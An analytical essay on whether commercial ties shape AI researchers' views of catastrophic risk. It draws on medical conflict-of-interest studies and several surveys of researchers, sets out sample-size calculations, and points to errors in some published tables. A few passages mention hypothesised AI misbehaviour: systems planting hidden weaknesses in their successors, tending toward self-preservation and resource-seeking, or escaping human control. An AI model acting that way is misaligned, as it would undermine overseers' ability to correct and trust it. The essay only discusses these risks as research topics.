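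The possibility that opposite effects cancel out also makes it easy for critics to defend the theory that money shapes views, whatever the evidence. Altman called AI a grave threat in 2015, and in late 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. A critic could argue that he advertised the danger while he needed attention and hid it once he had customers to lose. That may be true, but a critic who uses money to explain alarm, calm and an unchanged average would have blamed it whatever Altman or anyone else had said.

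Suppose that a survey has an 80% chance of finding company researchers less worried if ties make people play down the risk, and a 20% chance if ties have no effect. Finding that they are less worried would then favour the first theory four to one, and not finding it would favour the second by the same margin. The survey is informative only because one of its possible results would count against the first theory. A theory that ties make some people more worried and others less can also pass a test like this, but its supporters have to say in advance which people will be in each group.

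| Explanation | Expected difference in researchers with ties | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down | Less worried, especially about harms that lead to laws or lawsuits | Those with the most to lose from regulation are as worried as anyone else |
| Playing up | More worried about extreme future risks, mainly at companies that need investors | Alarm is no greater at companies that need investors than elsewhere |
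| Silence | Different in public, similar in confidence | The difference is just as large in confidential answers |
| Attention | Worried about different harms, though not necessarily more or less worried overall | Both groups rank the harms in the same order |
| Selection | Safety staff more worried than product staff, and already so before they were hired | The two kinds of staff held the same views before they were hired |
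| Closeness | Less certain about the models they train, whoever pays them | Researchers without ties who know the models equally well are more certain |

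## How has the link between money and opinion been tested in other fields?

Since the 1990s, medical researchers have studied whether people with ties to drug companies hold different opinions from people without them. They usually take a public dispute over a drug, sort the people who wrote about it by position, and check which of them had ties to the drug's maker. The climate study described earlier also sorted researchers by position, but it compared their citations rather than their ties.

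### Two disputes over drugs

In 1995 several articles questioned the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and chest pain. For *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues collected English-language articles on the dispute from March 1995 to September 1996, 70 of them according to Times Higher Education. They classified each article's position on using the drugs as supportive, neutral or critical, then asked the authors about their financial relationships with the drugs' manufacturers and with makers of competing treatments.

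*Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang, McCoy and colleagues, 2010) applied much the same design to rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that a 2007 analysis had linked to heart attacks. The team found 202 articles that commented on this risk, by 180 different first authors. One person recorded the authors' ties, and the team hid them from the two reviewers who judged each article, because a reviewer who knew that the maker had paid an author might read an ambiguous sentence as a defence of the drug. The reviewers independently decided whether each article presented the drug favourably (as not raising the risk), neutrally or unfavourably. They disagreed on 41 of 404 items and settled these by discussion.

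| Drug and author's position | Tie to a maker of the drug | Tie to any drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium-channel antagonists: supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Calcium-channel antagonists: neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Calcium-channel antagonists: critical | 37% | 43% |
| Rosiglitazone: favourable (31 authors) | 87% | 94% |
| Rosiglitazone: unfavourable (65 authors) | 20% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues found that authors with a favourable view of rosiglitazone were 3.4 times as likely to have a tie to a drug company as authors with an unfavourable view. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2.3 to 5.1. The result was similar among letters, commentaries and editorials alone.

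These percentages show how many of the people who hold a given view have ties. Critics of AI researchers usually want to know the reverse, how many of the people with ties hold that view. This can be calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts by excluding the 84 neutral authors. Of the rest, 29 of the 47 with a tie (62%) were favourable, compared with 2 of the 49 without one (4%). The gap is large, but 18 authors with ties were unfavourable, so a tie was a poor guide to any one author's view.

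It is also unclear whose money mattered. Of the authors who were favourable about rosiglitazone, 65% had ties to the makers of its main rival, pioglitazone, compared with 22% of the unfavourable ones. If payment simply made authors favour the company that paid them, ties to a competitor should go with criticism of the drug. However, most people with ties to the rival's makers also had ties to rosiglitazone's maker, so Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the two. The evidence from trials of these drugs is clearer. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found less favourable results when a competitor had paid for the trial.

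The authors' medical specialties could explain some of the association. Wang and colleagues note that cardiologists are less likely than diabetes specialists to have ties to the makers of these drugs, and that they may also worry more about heart attacks.

### Sponsored trials and expert votes

The largest body of evidence is about drug trials rather than opinions. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, combined 75 papers in the 2017 version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 other trials found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

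Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials were better at keeping people unaware of who was getting which treatment. Worse methods, at least as measured by these standard checks, therefore don't explain the gap. But *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) points out that a company can also test its drug against a weak rival treatment or choose a convenient dose. A trial designed that way can pass every check.

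Sismondo adds that companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most sponsored trials, even when academics appear as authors. A favourable conclusion may therefore reflect the company's control of the paper rather than a change in any researcher's opinion. A later review fits this explanation. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. However, trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerated the effect by 12% on average.

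The evidence on expert opinion is more relevant to the question about AI, but weaker. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies, apparently including the two on calcium-channel antagonists and rosiglitazone. Opinion pieces by authors with financial conflicts were 2.6 times as likely to favour a drug or device, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 7.6, which includes no difference. Across 17,816 individual votes on official advisory committees, members with conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (confidence interval 1.07 to 1.21).

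The committee votes are probably a better guide than the editorials to what a survey of AI researchers would find. People choose whether to write an editorial, and those with strong opinions or a company's encouragement may be the most likely to write one. Committee members have to answer a question that someone else has set. If the same ratio held in AI, and 50% of researchers without ties gave a particular answer, 57% of those with ties would give it. The ratio may not hold in AI, where even the direction of the effect is disputed.

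### Changed minds or chosen experts?

Drug companies may have won over their consultants, or they may have hired doctors who already liked their drugs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could, if the experimenters assigned the financial ties.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment with expert witnesses. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. The experts then scored each offender on two standard risk scales. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a typical expert on the prosecution's side scored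 an offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the other side did. Because the experts hadn't picked their side, the result can't be explained by experts choosing the side they already favoured.

Selection happens in the same profession, though. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists which parties they would accept work from in death penalty cases, and measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

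| Would accept work from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, or defence and court, but not prosecution | 18 | 2.0 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.2 |
| Anyone | 140 | 3.3 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.7 |

The strongest opponents of the death penalty were the most likely to be willing to work only for the defence. Nobody was willing to work only for the prosecution. The 42 who refused all such work resemble AI researchers who won't join any AI company, and they were also more opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for either side. Neal asked about willingness, not actual jobs, but the two studies together suggest that influence and selection can both occur in one group of experts.

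*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* reviews studies of company payments to doctors and their prescribing of opioids and other painkillers. Several studies linked payments in one year to prescribing in a later year, and larger or more frequent payments were associated with more prescribing. Even when the payments came first, companies may have sought out doctors who already prescribed heavily.

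### A protocol for AI researchers

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues judged each of the 21 studies they reviewed on how it chose documents, coded conflicts of interest, coded recommendations and dealt with confounders. Only one was adequate on all four, and 15 did not deal adequately with confounders. A study of AI researchers could use the same criteria.

The investigators should fix the sample in writing before they know anyone's position. They might draw names at random from everyone who published at three named machine learning conferences in a given year. This stops them from later adding a prominent sceptic or dropping one whose views are inconvenient. Nine of the 21 medical teams told Nejstgaard and colleagues they never had a written protocol. The sample should also include people who have never commented on risk, because a sample of published opinions overrepresents people who feel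 strongly.

The next step is to measure the researchers' positions, which investigators can do by asking everyone the same questions in a confidential survey. If they use public statements instead, two people should code each one independently, with names and employers removed. Coders may still recognize a famous researcher and should note when they do. The investigators can then repeat the analysis without those statements.

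Views on risk and views on policy need separate codes. Wang and colleagues combined them in one kind of case. If an author was neutral about the heart risk but wanted doctors to keep using the drug, they coded the author's view as favourable. The equivalent in AI would be to code someone as unworried because they oppose a licensing law, even though they give no estimate of the danger.

Someone who doesn't know the researchers' positions should identify their financial ties, using records as well as declarations. In Wang and colleagues' study, 90 of the 202 articles had authors with financial conflicts. Of these, 21 didn't disclose the conflicts, including three that declared there were none. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found much less disclosure in 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies. Of 254 authors, 135 had conflicts, but the guidelines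 disclosed conflicts for only three of them.

For AI researchers, the records would include CVs, company registers, grant acknowledgements and disclosures in other papers. These records will miss most private shareholdings, which matter more in AI than they did among the guideline authors, only 10 of whom were known to own shares. A confidential survey should therefore ask about equity directly.

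The investigators should code each kind of tie separately and record the company's name and the dates, so that an old internship doesn't count the same as a current job. They should also record whether the company approves what the researcher publishes, because the drug trials suggest that control can matter more than funding.

To control for topic and seniority, the investigators could match each company researcher with a university researcher who works on the same subject and has been publishing for about as long. They should also report the unmatched comparison, since an employer may have decided what someone works on. To learn whether jobs change researchers' views or researchers with certain views end up in certain jobs, they could survey doctoral students before their first job and again two years later.

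Finally, the investigators should publish the coding so that anyone who disagrees with a rule can change it, for example to count Hinton's years at Google as a tie, and rerun the analysis. Survey answers would have to be anonymous, and some details would have to stay private because in a small sample even a job title and a subfield might identify a person.

### How many researchers to ask

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference the investigators want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula for the number in each is

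n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of each group who are concerned about AI risk. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if there were no real difference, the study would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of the other are concerned. The part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. The formula gives 7.84 × 49, or about 384.2, so the study needs 385 people in each group. The table also shows how many people the investigators would have to invite if only 29% answered, as in Müller and Bostrom's TOP100.

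| Concerned in each group | Replies needed per group | Invitations per group at a 29% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 314 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 1,328 |
| 57% and 50% | 794 | 2,738 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 | 5,387 |

Halving the difference between two groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The gaps in the drug disputes were so large that fewer than a hundred authors who took a side were enough to reveal them. Detecting a gap the size of the one in the committee votes would take about 800 replies from each group.

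Surveying more university researchers does not easily make up for a shortage of company researchers. If 60% of company researchers and 50% of university researchers were concerned, but only 200 company researchers replied, the study would need about 3,400 university researchers to have the same power. Separate comparisons for safety staff and product staff would each need a full-size sample.

A study with 385 people in each group could also miss a smaller difference. Even if it found the same share concerned in both groups, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. Collecting more replies would not by itself remove non-response bias.

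## Do company and university researchers answer surveys differently?

Existing surveys of AI researchers fall well short of that protocol, but some record whether each person works at a company or a university, which allows a rough comparison. In the largest survey that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction, the two groups gave the same median answer. In another survey, they differed much more on whether they trusted companies to handle AI responsibly.

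### The AI Impacts survey

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people it emailed at working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

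Nearly all respondents estimated the risk of catastrophe in two ways. For one question, they assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also got one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The most general asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means.

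| Outcome | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Wording clearly affected the answers. People asked about the chance of extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI of any kind, even though the second question includes the first.

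Company and university researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. Their median answers on long-run outcomes were also close.

| Outcome | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. Company researchers gave slightly more weight to good outcomes but no less to bad ones.

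This is the best evidence for Alexander's claim that experts without company affiliations are just as concerned as experts with them. It also weakens both accusations about money. If company jobs made researchers complacent, the company median should be lower, and if they made researchers exaggerate the danger, it should be higher. Because the answers were anonymous, the result is evidence against unconscious bias but not against deliberate spin.

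Two groups can also have the same median even when their answers differ greatly. The median is the middle answer, and people tend to give round numbers. In this invented example, 100 company researchers and 100 university researchers answered as follows.

| Answer | University researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 45 |
| 5% | 25 | 30 |
| 20% | 45 | 25 |

Both groups have a median of 5%, but 45% of the university researchers and only 25% of the company researchers put the chance at 10% or more, the same 20-point gap as in the earlier invented poll. The averages would be about 10.6% and 7%. Grace and colleagues report only the median for each sector, so their result makes a large difference in medians unlikely but doesn't rule out a gap like this one.

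### Citations and experience

Highly cited researchers gave much the same answers as the other respondents. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report how many people in various groups gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

| Group | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
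| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

The most-cited researchers do not appear unusually worried or unusually calm in these figures, though the citation groups overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000. People with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less concerned than respondents as a whole, by about ten percentage points.

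Grace and colleagues also split respondents into four groups by citation count and found no significant effect on when they expected human-level AI. That comparison covered only 229 people, or about 57 in each group. With groups that small, a difference on a yes-or-no question would have to be about 25 percentage points to show up reliably, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. The result also doesn't show that citation count is unrelated to views on risk, because it concerns timing, and a researcher can expect human-level AI soon and think it will be safe.

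### A contradiction in the published tables

How much someone has thought about the subject could matter more than their employer, but the published figures on this contradict each other. In one table, 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Among people who had thought about them little or very little, 34% did. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so one of the tables is wrong. The journal version reprints both unchanged.

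The 71% figure is almost certainly the mistake. About 1,028 people, or 38% of all 2,704 respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject did so, they would account for about 790 of the 1,028. The 34% of the 621 people who had thought little about it would account for about 211 more. That would leave about 27 among the 970 who had thought about it a moderate amount, which is hard to believe.

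The numbers make sense if the table has two entries swapped. It shows that, among people who had thought a lot, 41% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 71% gave more than that to an extremely bad one. If those figures are swapped, about 37% of the middle group were concerned, which is between the 34% for people who had thought little and the 41% for people who had thought a lot. The difference between those two groups would then be about 7 percentage points, not 37.

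On the separate extinction questions, people who had thought more gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. This may be because studying the arguments makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

### Who replied

Company researchers were less likely than others to respond. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The 2024 version of the paper states that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as invitees in general. The journal version states that they were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which would make them about 65% as likely to respond as invitees in general. Either way, roughly one in ten company researchers responded, compared with 15% of everyone invited. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69%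 as likely to respond as invitees in general.

A low response rate among company researchers doesn't by itself bias the comparison, because each sector is analysed separately, but non-response bias could. Suppose only one in ten company researchers replied, partly because some worried employees were too nervous to answer. If 40% of those who replied put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but 55% of those who didn't reply would have done so, the true figure for all company researchers would be 53.5%, which is 13.5 percentage points above the survey result.

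Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that people alarmed about extinction could not easily have dominated it, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who started answering, 95% finished. Her strongest point is that the median stays at 5% among people who had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of such machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of worry about extinction.

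This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5% figure, but it doesn't show whether the company and university researchers who didn't respond had different views from each other. Grace accepts that some non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to find out how large it is.

### Disputes over framing and funding

In January 2024, many outlets reported that researchers in the survey saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered criticism of how AI Impacts had framed its questions and who had funded it. One problem with the headlines is that the questions covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

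In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a rival team at University College London (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain researchers are and doesn't let them describe the risks in another way.

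The second part of this complaint is only partly fair. AI Impacts also asked roughly half of its respondents how much concern eleven dangers deserved, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. Misinformation ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace agrees that researchers are unreliable forecasters, but says governments have to rely on someone's guesses. She adds that the answers disprove the idea that nobody working in AI is worried.

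The format of the question could also have inflated the numbers. In a study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would have rounded it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible, but people may not have such a precise number in mind before someone asks for one.

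These disputes matter a great deal for anyone quoting the 5%, but less for a comparison between sectors, because company and university researchers answered the same questions. A format that doubled everyone's answers would not change which group gave the higher ones.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, funded the survey. Their main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, so critics can suspect a commercial interest as well as an ideological one. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. A wish to please these donors would explain a high estimate of the risk better than it would explain why company and university researchers agree.

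AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. When the journal version of the 2023 results came out in October 2025, Grace still described the 2024 results as coming soon.

### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. Their final analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of them at universities or research organizations and 23% in industry or government.

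The UCL survey's response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, while Grace's FAQ gives 4%, based on the 4,260 in the analysis. Another 1,058 people completed the survey but were left out of the analysis, which required a "yes" on the consent form. By the measure closest to the one AI Impacts used, the UCL survey's response rate was about half that of the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

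Respondents to the UCL survey answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than estimating the probability of extinction. The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers.

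The team strongly emphasized that last figure. Its public summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But a person's greatest worry is a poor guide to their other worries. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents also ranked misinformation above the danger of a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, yet most of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

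The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. It put a further 4.0% of answers under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% under disempowerment. Some of these answers could describe routes to an existential catastrophe. If no answer was counted in more than one category, the five categories together account for 12% of answers, although many people in this wider group may have meant something less drastic.

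Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked a third kind of question. Of the 327 language researchers surveyed, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone could use these surveys to report that 3%, 36% or 58% of AI researchers take catastrophe seriously. Because the questions differ, it would be a mistake to compare company researchers in one survey with university researchers in another.

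### Sector differences at UCL

In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public was too worried about AI's risks. This result best fits the accusation that people with commercial ties play the danger down, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the researchers think AI is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might still think the public worries too much, because many people expect disaster next year or worry about the wrong things.

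In the other results that O'Donovan and colleagues give by sector, the differences are small.

| Answer | Company researchers | University researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% |

Company researchers more often named exaggeration of AI's powers as their greatest worry, which fits poorly with the criticism that they exaggerate those powers themselves. The environmental result looks more like self-interest, because the largest AI companies run huge data centres. But only about 48 people, 1.3% of all respondents, named the environment.

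O'Donovan and colleagues print the same p-value, 0.00002, for the hype and environment comparisons and for a comparison of privacy worries between people who think AGI is inevitable and people who don't. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Three comparisons of different sizes are unlikely to share such a small p-value, so at least one is probably a copying error.

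If company researchers gave 23% of the written answers, the rounded percentages imply p-values of roughly 0.0003 for hype and 0.05 for jobs. The actual p-values would be higher, because the 23% includes answers from people who worked for governments.

Testing this many categories makes weak results harder to trust. Fifty tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average, even if the sectors were identical. A common correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.001. The p-value for the difference over hype is close to or below that threshold, but the p-value for the difference over jobs is well above it.

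Worry about hype differed more by researchers' beliefs about AGI than by sector. Of those who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. This difference of 8 percentage points is more than twice the difference between the sectors. If companies employ more researchers who do not think AGI is inevitable, that could explain some of the sector difference.

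The question about training data is the survey's best test of self-interest, because a rule requiring permission from every creator would cost AI companies a lot of money. Company researchers supported that rule almost as often as university researchers, and O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 8 percentage points. The result is only modest evidence that money has little effect on researchers' views about risk, because the question was about policy rather than risk and many of the company researchers may have worked for firms that don't train large models.

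*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. Neither publication breaks down worries about existential risk by sector. A breakdown would have involved few people anyway, because only about 126 mentioned existential risk. If that group had the same mix of sectors as the full survey, about 29 of them worked outside universities.

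O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that their results support MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it. They mostly compared researchers with the public and did not compare people who train large models with people who only use them. On the training-data question, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in an earlier poll, which suggests that researchers were less uncertain than the public.

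### Trust in companies

The largest known difference between the sectors is in their confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey of 1,013 experts in the United States. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no such confidence, compared with 39% of those at companies.

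A difference of 21 percentage points is substantial, but the question measures trust in a group that includes the company experts' own employers. Most people would be uncomfortable saying they work for an irresponsible company. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to take jobs at them, so the difference could have existed before anyone was hired. Company experts may know about safety work that outsiders never see.

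Researchers' trust in AI companies may not reflect how dangerous they think AI is. A professor may think that AI companies are reckless with people's data and that their systems are far too weak to threaten humanity. On Pew's question, she would count as lacking confidence in companies, although she puts existential risk close to zero. An engineer at Anthropic may believe that AI could kill everyone and that his employer is handling the danger as well as anyone could. He would count as confident, although he is much more worried about extinction than she is.

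In the AI Impacts survey, university and company researchers gave the same median probability of extinction. If distrust of companies usually led researchers to expect catastrophe, the university median should have been higher. This suggests that researchers fairly often distrust companies without expecting catastrophe, but the inference is rough because the two surveys reached different people and asked their questions a year apart.

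Asking about companies in general also hides differences between them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, in which 524 of the 2,652 people invited (20%) replied. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies but low trust in Facebook. A company researcher may therefore trust her own employer but lack confidence in its competitors, and she would have to average the two to answer a single question about "companies".

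Zhang and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in that survey was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey four years later. AI Impacts had already found a median of 5% in 2016, so the change probably doesn't reflect a steady rise in concern. This is another example of how two surveys of similar people can differ by more than company and university researchers do within one survey.

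### Familiarity with safety ideas

Any difference between company and university researchers could come from how familiar they are with AI safety, as well as from their employers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and asked which AI safety ideas they knew. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation and resources. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas.

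Familiarity with the safety arguments could therefore be a confounder, like research topic in the earlier invented poll. If company researchers are more likely than university researchers to know these arguments, they could report more worry even if working at a company had no direct effect on their views.

Correcting for familiarity with these arguments could also hide an effect of working at a company, if companies teach the arguments to new staff. Field's survey can't show whether knowing the arguments makes people worried or worried people seek them out, and its 111 volunteers may not represent AI researchers in general.

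Expert panels include even fewer people from frontier companies, the ones building the most capable models. A 2026 study included nine. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. If five of the nine agreed with a statement, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all frontier-company experts who agree would run from about 21% to 86%. Later rounds don't make up for the small number, because the experts have seen the group's views by then and their answers are no longer independent.

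### What sector averages miss

The surveys found the largest difference where they asked about companies and little or none where they asked about catastrophe.

| Question | What it measures | Company researchers | University researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction or similar (2023) | View on risk | Median 5% | Median 5% |
| Probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome (2023) | View on risk | Median 5% | Median 5% |
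| Greatest worry about AI (2024) | Which harm comes first | Hype 7%, environment 0% | Hype 4%, environment 2% |
| Whether the public worries too much (2024) | View of other people's concern | Agreed more often | Agreed less often |
| Explicit permission for training data (2024) | View on regulation | 43% in favour | 47% in favour |
| Little or no confidence in US companies (2024) | Trust in companies | 39% | 60% |

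"Company researcher" is a very broad category in all these surveys. It includes both people who build frontier models and people who improve a supermarket's stock forecasts, although only the first group is likely to have a large financial stake in public attitudes to AI. Suppose that 30 out of 300 company respondents work at frontier companies. If 80% of those 30 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, compared with 40% of everyone else, including university respondents, the figure for all company respondents would be 44%. The 40-point difference between frontier company researchers and everyone else would appear as a 4-point difference between companies and universities, which even the larger surveys might not detect.

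The surveys also average product staff and safety staff together. As the earlier example showed, a company could make one group less worried and the other more worried without changing its average. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team reports separate results for the two groups, so their surveys can't rule this out.

None of these comparisons accounts for equity, which university researchers can hold too. If equity affects people's views more than salary does, a comparison by employer could miss most of the effect.

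Seniority could also hide a difference between company and university researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, people with at least 20 years in their field were less concerned than respondents as a whole. If company researchers tend to be younger, their age would make them look more worried, which could offset any tendency of their jobs to make them less worried. Senior staff also usually have more equity and more say over what their company does. Because junior staff far outnumber executives and each response counts equally, the average for company researchers mostly reflects people with less equity and influence.

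## What do the positions of the most-cited researchers show?

Surveys cover thousands of anonymous researchers, but people arguing in public usually cite a few famous ones. In 2023 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, posted that the "top three cited AI scientists" all believed the technology could kill every living thing on Earth. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”* quotes the post, in which PauseAI also said that all three had arguably put safety before money. PauseAI was referring to Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist.

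Three people are too few to show whether views on risk are associated with commercial ties, so it helps to look at more of the field's well-known researchers.

### Ten highly cited researchers

Bengio, Hinton, Sutskever, LeCun, Ian Goodfellow, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick, Andrew Zisserman, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals each have hundreds of thousands of citations on Google Scholar. They are not an exact top ten, because others could also belong on the list, such as the three co-authors of Kaiming He on the most-cited paper of this century, according to Scientific American. This group wasn't chosen in advance from one database on one date, so it illustrates how such a comparison works but can't show what share of top researchers are worried.

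In June 2026, Bengio told Bloomberg that he should have seen earlier that the field was building something very powerful "that we don't know how to control" (Cooper, 2026, *AI Pioneer Admits*). He mentioned cyberattacks, engineered viruses and AI systems that might plant hidden weaknesses in their successors.

Hinton is also still worried. At a conference in August 2026 he said there was "a lot to worry about", according to Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. His estimates of the risk vary. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives his estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that in 2024 he personally put the existential threat at more than 50%. The lower range may allow for the views of colleagues who disagree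 with him.

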